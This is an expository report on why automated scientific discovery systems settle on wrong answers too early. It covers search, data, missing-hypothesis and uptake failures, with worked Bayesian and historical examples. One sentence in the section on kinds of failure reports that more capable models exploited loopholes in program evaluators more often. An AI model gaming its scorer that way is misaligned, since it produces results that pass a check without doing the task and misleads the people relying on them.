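# Premature convergence in automated scientific discovery systems

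## What does it mean for a discovery system to settle too early?

An automated discovery system is software, sometimes with a laboratory attached, that proposes hypotheses, tests them against data and reports an answer. Most recent systems generate their hypotheses with a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on huge quantities of text and can write both prose and code. A discovery system converges prematurely when it settles on an answer that further search or better data would have overturned. Often it stops because that answer scored well.

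### The loop

Discovery systems work in a loop with five parts. The *hypothesis space* is the set of answers the system can propose. The *data* are the observations it can test them on. The *scorer*, which ranks the candidates, may be a measure of fit to the data, a benchmark, a simulator, or another language model acting as reviewer. The system also needs a *stopping rule* and a way to choose its next step, which might be a new candidate or a new measurement. The best-scoring answer so far is the *incumbent*, and further search usually starts from it.

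*AgentDiscover* (2026) states the problem compactly for the case where every candidate is a computer program x. A fixed evaluator E runs the program and returns a score E(x), where higher is better, and the system searches for a high-scoring program within its evaluation budget. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, break the usual cycle into stages. The system picks one or more parent programs from a database based on their scores and puts their code in a prompt with a description of the problem. The LLM returns an edit, the evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and the result goes back into the database. The cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

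The hypothesis space of a system that writes Python programs is easy to overestimate, because it contains only the programs that the system's LLM, as prompted, has a realistic chance of writing, rather than every possible program. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that went through hypothesis, prediction, code, test and reconciliation on every iteration. Its developers removed parts of that procedure in a preregistered comparison, found that the procedure contributed little, and concluded that the agents had been sampling what training had already put into the model's weights. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that when some agents criticise and re-rank the ideas of others, the critics can only reorder what the underlying model has already produced.

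### Three kinds of system

Three main kinds of discovery system were in use in 2026. One is program search with an automatic scorer, and AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. The user supplies the scorer, and an LLM rewrites the better-scoring programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. By May 2026 engineers were also applying AlphaEvolve to code for computing on encrypted data (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

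Research agents analyse data that someone else has collected, using an LLM that plans steps, runs tools and reads the results in a loop. *Kosmos* (2025) presents one. The user provides an objective and a dataset, and the system alternates between analysing data, searching the literature and generating hypotheses, keeping its findings in a shared store. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, but the measurements are still the ones in the user's dataset.

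A laboratory run in a closed loop can make new measurements. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to work on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. The model designed experiments, the robots ran them, and the results fed into the next designs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction compositions over six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% reduction in cost per gram relative to the previous state of the art.

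The difference between these kinds that matters most here is how quickly and reliably a wrong answer can be detected. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant accepts or rejects a mathematical proof within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while an attempt to make the material can take months and its result still needs interpreting. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast for biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

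### Where the term comes from

The term "premature convergence" comes from work on genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of symbols, and breed new ones by copying, mixing and slightly altering the better members. James Baker called premature convergence a common problem at the field's first international conference in July 1985. In his paper, published in Grefenstette's *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985), he traced it to lost variation. Once every member of the population has the same value at some position, mixing members can't bring back a lost value or produce solutions that need it.

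Baker built a test function to provoke premature convergence. More than 99.5% of the search space was a gentle slope, and the rest held a steep, high spike. On the slope, candidates scored worse if they had the values needed at the top of the spike. In his run, a single candidate landed on the spike in the third generation and its descendants crowded out the rest. By the sixth generation, the population was rapidly losing values and no longer had those it needed to climb the spike.

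Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, defines premature convergence as the collapse of a population into near-copies before the algorithm has explored the space properly. His survey includes a function that scores a string of n zeros and ones by the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. In one variant, the all-ones string earns a bonus, which makes it the *global optimum*, the answer that no alternative beats. All-zeros is a *local optimum*, an answer that beats every small variation of itself but is not the best overall. Flipping any single digit lowers its score. If the whole population has become all-zeros and each mutation flips each digit independently with probability 1/n, a mutation has probability 1/nⁿ of reaching all-ones in one step, because it must flip all n digits together. For n = 30, that is about one in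 2 × 10⁴⁴.

A population can also become uniform by converging on the global optimum, so uniformity alone does not prove that anything went wrong. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) therefore distinguishes premature convergence from loss of diversity, and uses "premature convergence" only for convergence on a suboptimal answer.

In the wider sense of the term, a lone research agent can also converge prematurely, for example by running three analyses and writing up the first plausible result. The wider sense also doesn't assume that the score is correct, an assumption that is harmless in Sudholt's example. In science a score usually measures fit to a finite set of observations, and new observations can reorder the candidates. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, treat research as optimisation and every published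 result as a local optimum, but they add that the evaluation criteria must also change as research proceeds.

### Four failures

A system can settle too early for at least four reasons. This classification is the report's own. A toy case can show all four. The hidden law is y = x², and the system starts with two error-free measurements, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose it reports y = x. This is a *data failure*, meaning that the existing data favour a wrong answer or, as here, cannot distinguish it from the right one. The line and the square agree at 0 and 1, so neither repeating the measurements at those two points nor doing more computing would distinguish them. A measurement at any other point would. At x = 2, for example, the line predicts 2 and the square predicts 4.

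Suppose the system now has that third point, (2, 4), and its hypothesis space contains both straight lines and the square. It starts from y = x and improves the fit by making small changes to the slope and intercept. It arrives at y = 2x − ⅓, which has a total squared error of ⅔, against 4 for the original line. No further small change helps, so it stops without trying the square, whose error is zero. This is a *search failure*, because the hypothesis space contained a better answer that the existing data favoured, but the system never reached it. The system needs to try candidates that differ more from its current one, and doesn't need more measurements.

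If the system can propose only straight lines, it reaches the same formula for a different reason. This is a *missing-hypothesis failure*, in which the right answer lies outside the hypothesis space. Searching harder among lines won't help. Extra measurements at x = 3 and x = 4 would make the misfit clearer, which is a useful warning, but the system can't report a curve until someone or something adds curves to the space.

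In the last case, the system can propose y = x², measures 4 at x = 2, and still reports y = x. Perhaps it dismissed the reading as noise, or recorded it in a log that the final step did not use. This is an *uptake failure*, in which the system has contrary evidence but does not change its answer. Collecting a second reading of 4 may not help. The fix has to be made in the step that turns results into conclusions.

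A user who sees only a straight line and a system that has stopped searching cannot tell which of these has happened, and a wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of work. Real cases are also less clear-cut than the toy example. Zhang and colleagues had an archive of 414 programs for solving a class of logic puzzles, and one of their scorers predicted performance on large puzzles from performance on small ones. It ranked a program that nobody had tested beyond 320 variables second and a program that had handled 1,810 sixth. The search had found both programs, and the missing step was to test the second-ranked one on larger puzzles.

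The discovery of quasicrystals illustrates a missing hypothesis better than examples from software do. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers' theory of periodic crystals ruled out, and his colleagues were hostile for years. The pattern came from a quasicrystal, a kind of solid that the accepted classification did not include. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical model trained on the literature of the time would have discarded the pattern. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (2026) raises the same worry about agents that treat established scientific principles as fixed constraints.

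The kind of system also affects which of the four failures are likely. When AlphaEvolve's evaluator counts the edges of a graph, the count is exact, so early settling mostly comes from poor search or missing hypotheses, provided the evaluator has no loophole for a program to exploit. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models exploited loopholes more often. An agent like Kosmos, working on somebody else's dataset, is also at risk of data failure, which it cannot fix by itself.

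### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

Probability theory gives a standard account of how evidence should move an answer. The *prior* P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before a new observation d, and the *posterior* P(h | d) is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the probability of the observation if h is true, and P(d) is its average probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Suppose the line y = x has a prior of 0.9 and the square y = x² has a prior of 0.1. Readings at x = 0 and x = 1 are equally probable under both, so the posteriors remain 0.9 and 0.1 however many readings arrive. A reading of 4 at x = 2, from an instrument with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.5, is about 3,000 times as probable under the square as under the line, and it raises the square's posterior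 to roughly 0.997. In a missing-hypothesis failure, the square's prior is zero, and no evidence can raise it because the update multiplies the prior. In a search failure, the system never calculates the square's posterior. In an uptake failure, the system has the reading but doesn't update the probabilities.

Some program searches have this structure explicitly. *SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) targets a distribution that weights each program by the probability that the LLM would write it for the given problem, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the program's score. That probability acts as the prior, so a program the LLM would almost never write needs a very high score to make up for it.

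### Stopping is not the error

A system that never settled would never report anything. Settling on y = x after two measurements may be sensible if a third would be very expensive and little depends on the answer. Whether the system settled prematurely depends on what further work would have revealed, which is information the system does not have when it stops.

Most existing stopping rules end a run after a fixed amount of effort or when progress stalls. Ishibashi and colleagues end their runs at 40 million tokens, the units of text that an LLM reads and writes. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) treats a run as converged when the best candidate has not improved by a set threshold within a set percentage of the budget. *AlphaLab* (2026) had a similar rule, to stop after twenty experiments without improvement, but a hard limit of fifty experiments always ended the run first.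 Its results improved rapidly over roughly the first fifteen experiments and then plateaued, typically within 5% of the final value by experiment 25 to 30.

A plateau of that kind is weak evidence that the system has found a good answer. Jiang and colleagues observe that existing program-search systems cannot distinguish a population that has converged on a high-scoring region from one that has stalled at a local optimum, which is why their designers fix the number of iterations in advance. The straight-line fit in the toy case would pass any test based on lack of improvement, because its error would stay at ⅔ however long the system kept adjusting the slope.

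## Why can the best answer to the available data be wrong?

A flawless search can still end on a wrong answer because it only finds the candidate that best fits the available observations. Those observations may be inadequate (data failure), or the correct hypothesis may not be among the candidates (missing-hypothesis failure). More data of the same kind rarely fixes either problem and often makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

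### Odds that never move

Take Bayes' rule for hypothesis A, divide it by Bayes' rule for hypothesis B, and P(d) drops out:

P(A | d) / P(B | d) = [P(d | A) / P(d | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the fraction in the first bracket, the *likelihood ratio*. If A and B give the same probability to every possible result, as the line and the square did at x = 0 and x = 1, the ratio is always 1 and the odds never change.

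A system can become more confident in a hypothesis even when the data don't favour it over a rival. Say hypothesis A has a prior of 0.6, B has 0.1, and several others share the remaining 0.3. An experiment rules out the others but can't distinguish A from B, so the posterior of A rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If B is true, the system is now much more confident in a false answer.

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the general form of the problem. They split the unknowns into two parts, θ₁ and θ₂. θ₂ is *nonidentifiable* if, once θ₁ is known, the data y add no information about θ₂: p(θ₂ | θ₁, y) = p(θ₂ | θ₁). This happens exactly when the probability of the data given θ₁ does not depend on θ₂.

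Planetary positions, for example, cannot separately determine the gravitational constant G and the Sun's mass M. A light planet at distance r accelerates towards the Sun at GM/r², so its positions fix the product GM very precisely but carry no information about how that product divides into G and M. Centuries of further planetary positions would not have helped. Henry Cavendish's laboratory experiment in 1798 did help, because it measured the attraction between lead balls instead of the Sun's pull on a planet. An astronomer could have calculated G from the product and a prior guess about M, but the result would have been only as good as the guess, since learning of that sort comes through the prior, as Sosa and colleagues note.

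### Kepler and the missing 8 arcminutes

Exact ties are less common than near ties, where rival hypotheses predict slightly different results but the instrument is too coarse to distinguish them. Suppose two hypotheses' predictions differ by Δ, and the instrument's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A reading that exactly matches one prediction favours that hypothesis by a factor of exp(Δ²/2σ²).

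Johannes Kepler's work on Mars is the classic case. He began with a theory that the five Platonic solids fit between the spheres of the six known planets. The mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's observations, ten times more precise than any before them, to test the theory. They disagreed with it by about 10%. Kepler then spent years on other arrangements. One model with a circular orbit came within 8 arcminutes of Brahe's positions for Mars, about a quarter of the apparent width of the Moon. Kepler refused to accept the discrepancy and eventually replaced the circle with an ellipse.

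Ptolemy worked to an accuracy of about 10 arcminutes. With σ = 10 and Δ = 8, the formula shows that a single reading favours the right orbit by a factor of only 1.4. Brahe's positions were accurate to roughly 2 arcminutes, and with σ = 2 the factor is about 3,000. Twenty-five of the coarser readings carry as much information as one of Brahe's if their errors are independent. But if a misaligned instrument shifts every reading the same way, averaging doesn't remove the shift.

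A system can miss elliptical orbits even when its data are precise. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha simulated 30 years of daily observations of a Sun and a Mars-like planet, printed to a thousandth of a degree. He removed the labels and gave the file to ChatGPT Pro as measurements from a "nanocircuit". The model worked for 67 minutes. It tried circles, added more as Ptolemy had, reached a Sun-centred arrangement, and stalled. When Panchekha then revealed the ellipses, the model checked them against the file and ranked them above its own description. This looks like a search failure, because the data favoured an answer that the model could recognise but had not found. However, this was a single informal run, and Panchekha concedes that hiding the spherical geometry of the measurements may have made the task too hard.

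### A rule from six planets

Few data points leave room for many formulas. In the eighteenth century Johann Titius and Johann Bode noticed that the distances of the planets from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, nearly follow

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury gets 0.4 alone, and n = 3 was empty.

| Body | Discovered | Rule | Observed |
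|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | antiquity | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | antiquity | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | antiquity | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | antiquity | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | antiquity | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Astronomers found Uranus within about 2% of the next distance in the Titius-Bode series, and Ceres within about 1% of the distance for the gap between Mars and Jupiter. Both predictions came before the data, so people had good reason to take the rule more seriously. But the rule's distance for Neptune, discovered later, was 29% too high, and Tao calls the rule a numerical fluke.

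He also points out that Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to its distance from the Sun, rested on the same handful of planets, and he thinks Kepler was lucky. The law has held up for planets discovered since. It gives the period in years as the distance in astronomical units raised to the power 3/2, which for Neptune is 165 years, matching the observed value. But Kepler's formula was less risky than Titius and Bode's because he had only one exponent to adjust. They had three numbers, an exception for Mercury and an empty slot, which is a lot of freedom for fitting six planets. A discovery system that tries thousands of formulas on a small dataset has far more freedom, even if the formula it reports looks simple.

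### Equal fit, and worse fit

More data and more precise measurements don't help to choose between theories that predict the same results. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. They sent light along two perpendicular arms and back. If both arms have length L and the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v along one of them, the round trip should take (2L/c)/(1 − v²/c²) along that arm and (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²) along the other, where c is the speed of light. Michelson and Morley found no detectable difference.

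Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten in the direction of travel. If the first arm shrinks to √(1 − v²/c²) of its length, a reduction of about five parts in a billion at the Earth's orbital speed, the two times become equal. Albert Einstein's special relativity of 1905 dropped the ether and assumed that light has the same speed for every observer in uniform motion, which also makes the times equal. Djajadikerta notes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that the two theories at first explained the known data about equally well. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's because it was simpler and led to new results, notably the equivalence of mass and energy.

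When two theories fit the data equally well, a preference for the simpler one belongs in the prior, in Bayesian terms. Designers can build this preference into a system, for example by penalising long formulas, but it is not a safe way to choose between theories. Djajadikerta mentions J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" atom, a ball of positive charge dotted with electrons, which was simple and agreed with what physicists knew at the time but was wrong.

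A better theory can also fit the data no better than its rival at first, or even worse. The historian Owen Gingerich compared sixteenth-century planetary tables with modern calculations and found errors of about the same size in the Ptolemaic tables and those based on Copernicus's Sun-centred system. Tao probably overstated the difference when he told Patel that Copernicus's system was much less accurate than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for over a millennium. On either account, ranking theories by accuracy would not have favoured the Sun-centred system. Its accuracy improved when Kepler gave the planets elliptical orbits, more than sixty years after Copernicus published.

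The data were only part of the problem. A Sun-centred system with elliptical orbits would have been more accurate than both sets of tables, even on older observations. But a search that makes one change at a time, first the centre and then the shape of the orbits, can reach that system only by accepting a step that doesn't improve accuracy.

One observation even seemed to count against the right idea. If the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should shift against distant ones over the year, and the Greeks who heard this proposal from Aristarchus in the third century BC saw no shift. The shift is real, but the stars are so far away that it is under one arcsecond, far too small for Brahe to measure, and astronomers did not detect it until the 1830s. Anyone who tested the theory this way, assuming the stellar distances then thought plausible, would have rated it lower.

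### A model that predicts orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also arrive at Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind LLMs, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data (R² > 0.9999).

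They then trained the model a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had already been using gravity should learn this easily. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, this model predicted the rest badly. In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula matching a set of numbers, to find the law that the predicted forces followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so it did not depend on distance. The test could be passed, because the same procedure found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison predictor with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

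Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had assembled piecemeal rules of thumb. The training data help explain how it could score almost perfectly without having learned gravity. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows an exact ellipse, and Kepler's geometric laws give the same positions as Newton's law of gravity at every moment. A score based only on positions therefore can't favor a model that has learned gravity over one that has learned Kepler's laws, even across many millions of systems.

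Models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello chose legal moves about 90% of the time or better. When researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. Checking only whether the next move is correct can't distinguish between two boards that allow the same moves.

Poor design also contributed to the orbit result. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original model had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this imperfectly, and so could not calculate distances well. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate, and varied how many past positions the model could see.

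With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions suit Newton's mechanics because, over a short time step, the current position and the one before it are enough to calculate the next.

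The ellipse-fitting network predicted better because it draws on a hundred points, so noise in any one of them matters less. Anyone choosing between the two networks by prediction error, the usual criterion, would have kept the one that fits Kepler's ellipses and discarded the one that uses Newton's force. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in situations unlike the training data, but they did not test this. They also knew in advance to look for force, which someone searching for an unknown law would not know.

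### When the truth is not on the list

In all these cases, someone could have written down the right hypothesis. When the right hypothesis lies outside the hypothesis space, Bayesian updating still divides all the probability among the hypotheses inside it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain technical conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses as observations accumulate. That set depends on the true source of the data and on what the prior allows. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for much larger hypothesis spaces, where the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

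This divergence measures how badly a hypothesis Q predicts data that really come from P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible results x. It equals the average, per observation, of the log probability under the truth, P, minus the log probability under Q. It is zero only when Q and P agree.

For example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the system can consider only two values, 50% and 80%. The divergence from the truth is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020 for the 50% hypothesis, and the same formula gives 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis. On average, each toss adds the difference, about 0.085, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 50%. Starting from even odds, 100 tosses with 60 heads put the odds at about 4,700 to 1, and 1,000 tosses with 600 heads put them at about 5 × 10³⁶ to 1. The system then assigns a probability of almost 1 to the coin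 being fair, although the coin is biased towards heads.

The posterior can't show that both hypotheses are wrong, because it compares them only with each other. Separately checking each hypothesis against the data would help. A fair coin gives 500 heads in 1,000 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 heads is more than six standard deviations above the mean. But someone has to run that check, and it works only when the nearest wrong hypothesis makes predictions that clearly differ from the data.

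Berk also showed that belief need not settle when several wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads or 100 tails is ordinary, and it puts the odds at about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the hypotheses. Later tosses can bring the odds back to even. A system that checked at almost any moment would be nearly certain of one hypothesis, but which one would depend on when it checked.

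### Cholera and the height of the ground

In the physician William Farr's records of London's 1849 cholera epidemic, mortality fell steadily with height above the Thames. Like most doctors of the time, Farr believed that foul air caused disease, and foul air would collect in low places. The pattern was real, but low districts were also closer to the contaminated river. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but could not have identified a waterborne microorganism as the cause, because nobody had recorded one. Elevation was the closest proxy in the records.

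Unlike the 50% coin, Farr's rule fitted the data well, so a check for misfit would not have exposed its error. More death records from London would have confirmed the rule. A change in the water supply helped expose the error by breaking the link between height and water. In 1852 one of south London's water companies, Lambeth, moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, while its competitor, Southwark and Vauxhall, kept drawing from the dirty stretch. The two companies supplied neighbouring houses in many streets. When cholera returned in 1854, the physician John Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among the customers of Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 among those of Lambeth. Neighbours live at the same height and breathe the same air, so Farr's theory predicted no such gap.

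John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water but did not identify the organism that caused it. Researchers like Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch needed microscopes and culture dishes to identify germs as the cause of disease. A better analysis of the death registers Snow used would not have provided the evidence these tools did.

### What did the A-Lab make?

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, had its own instruments but still ran into both kinds of failure, according to its critics. It tried to make inorganic compounds that the Materials Project, a database of calculations, listed as stable but not yet made. Robots mixed and heated powders and recorded how each product scattered X-rays. An algorithm fitted the resulting pattern of peaks, decided whether the target had formed, and adjusted the recipe if it hadn't. In November 2023 the laboratory's developers reported that it had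 made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their main objection was that the predictions did not account for *disorder*. The calculations gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share a set of positions at random, and the result is frequently a material that chemists have known for decades. The Materials Project, which was used both to choose targets and to judge whether materials were new, contains no disordered compounds, so the most likely product was missing from it. They judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the predicted ordered compounds.

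For some targets, X-ray measurements could hardly have shown which compound had been made. How an atom scatters X-rays depends on its number of electrons, and tin and antimony have nearly the same number, so swapping them barely changes the pattern. One target, an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony, has a calculated pattern almost identical to that of a known disordered compound. Repeating the X-ray measurement would have done little to distinguish the two. In such cases, Leeman and colleagues write, chemists have to use another technique.

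For other targets, the data did contain evidence against the claimed result. An ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel should produce a peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none there. The A-Lab analysis fitted a disordered structure instead and still counted the target as made. This is closer to an uptake failure, because the evidence was available but did not change the conclusion. Leeman and colleagues also found very poor fits for 18 of the 36 compounds that the developers had classed as full successes.

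Chemistry World reported that Gerbrand Ceder, whose group ran the laboratory, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later re-analysed the patterns by hand in a formal response, *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes, and classed the other four as inconclusive from X-ray data alone. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the corrected record as support for automated synthesis guided by X-rays, with those four compounds still unresolved.

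The two sides are now closer than the numbers 36 and zero suggest. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the corrected count of 36 out of 57 includes partially disordered versions of the targets. The developers can therefore count a sample as a success while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material. The robots did make many compounds, but the claim that they had discovered dozens of materials unknown to science has not held up.

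Di Gianluca and colleagues also ran their own test, with a stricter standard. They picked 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly so and tried to make them by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Three formed new compounds in a predicted ordered structure. Ten formed disordered versions of the prediction, and most of the rest came out as mixtures or unidentified phases. One target that the Materials Project labelled "theoretical" was already in the standard catalogue of known crystals. Arc melting is only one way to make a compound, so the failures do not prove that the other compounds cannot exist. An earlier group that Di Gianluca and colleagues cite succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts after restricting itself to a single family of well-understood compounds.

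### Where no observation can intervene

Every case so far depended on an observation that no one had yet made. The same can happen in mathematics when the evidence consists of examples. The function li(x) estimates how many primes there are up to x, and J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the true count overtakes this estimate infinitely often. Yet the estimate has been slightly too high at every x anyone has checked, up to 10¹⁹, so a system that learned from those cases would report with very high confidence that it is always too high.

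A proof covers even the cases that nobody has checked. Once a computer has verified every step, as with the computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, no later observation can overturn the theorem. People can still misjudge what the theorem means if the formal statement does not quite express the question they had in mind, but they can discover this by reading the definitions. The remaining risk is search failure, in which a system settles for a weaker bound than it could have proved or abandons a true statement a few steps short of its proof. Someone may later improve on the system's answer without making the theorem it proved false.

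## Why can a system that runs its own experiments stop learning?

A discovery system with its own laboratory can often make the measurement it lacks, but it may never do so, because its current beliefs determine which experiments it runs. Once it stops testing an option, it gets no more evidence about that option, so an unlucky early result can mislead it permanently. A wrong model makes this worse, because it can lead the system to avoid the experiments that would expose the error.

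### Losing a better method

Suppose a laboratory has a method that succeeds exactly half the time. A new method succeeds 70% of the time, but the system isn't given this rate. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and uses the new method as long as the method's estimated success rate is at least one half.

After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives an estimated rate of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is at least one half exactly when s ≥ f. So the system stops when failures first exceed successes, which is when s − f reaches −1. This difference is a random walk that starts at 0 and moves up by one with probability 0.7 or down by one with probability 0.3.

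Let h be the probability that the walk ever gets one step below where it is now. The first trial may fail, with probability 0.3, and that is enough. Otherwise the walk has gone up, and it must come down two steps. Each of those steps has probability h, because the walk behaves the same way from every position. So

h = 0.3 + 0.7h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. If h were 1, the walk would be certain to fall one step, then another, and so on without limit, which is impossible for a walk that gains 0.4 per trial on average. So h is 3/7, or about 43%.

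Most of that risk comes at the start. In 30% of runs, the new method fails its first trial, and the system estimates the method's success rate at one third and drops it. The estimate then never changes, because using the old method gives no information about the new one. On average, the laboratory gets one fewer success in every five uses than it would with the new method.

By the same argument, the probability that the system permanently rejects a new method with success rate p above one half is (1 − p)/p. It loses a method that works 90% of the time in 11% of runs, and one that works 60% of the time in 67% of runs, so modest improvements are the most likely to be lost. If the new method works less than half the time, the system always drops it eventually, because the walk drifts downwards and is certain to reach −1. If the true success rates of new methods were spread evenly between 0 and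 1, as the prior assumes, the system would permanently reject about 39% of the methods that beat the old one.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against risky and novel options, because an option with variable results is more likely to start badly and a novel one often performs poorly until people have practiced it.

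The bias can arise even if the learner only samples an option less after bad results, rather than avoiding it altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all its observations has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. This happens because the extra observations dilute a good start more than a bad one. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 after ten more observations, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −2/3 after one more.

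Bayesian learners allow for the size of their samples, and Denrell proved that their errors cancel out when averaged over many learners. But most of them still underestimate the option they are evaluating, at least when the prior and the payoffs are both normally distributed. *Rational learning and information sampling* also proves that systematic errors can persist even when learners process their data perfectly and know how their sample arose. A discovery system therefore cannot use better statistics at the end of a run to make up for observations it never made.

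Slower adaptation helps, as Denrell and March found, but it also means the system takes longer to drop poor methods. Suppose the system in the first example drops the new method only when failures exceed successes by four. The walk then has to fall four steps, so the probability of dropping a method that works 70% of the time is (3/7)⁴, or 3.4%. If the new method works only 30% of the time, the system needs ten trials on average to drop it, up from two and a half.

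### Optimal experimenters can stop too

The rule in the example is greedy, because it ignores the value of the information a trial might provide. Even a system that weighs this value correctly can fail to find the better option, as Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. He considered a shop that repeatedly chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. If the shop discounts future profits, even its optimal policy can settle permanently on the wrong price.

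In the example of the two methods, suppose each use counts 1% less than the one before, so all future uses together are worth 99 present ones. After n failures in a row, one more trial of the new method forgoes an expected ½ − 1/(n + 2) successes. Even if that trial revealed the exact success rate, the expected gain would be at most 99 × (½)ⁿ⁺²/(n + 2). At n = 4 the expected loss is 0.33 and the gain is at most 0.26, so an optimal system abandons the new method after four straight failures, if not sooner. A method that works 70% of the time fails four times in a row with probability 0.3⁴, so the optimal policy abandons it in at least 0.8% of runs. That is far better than 43%, but a system that discounts future uses more heavily would do worse.

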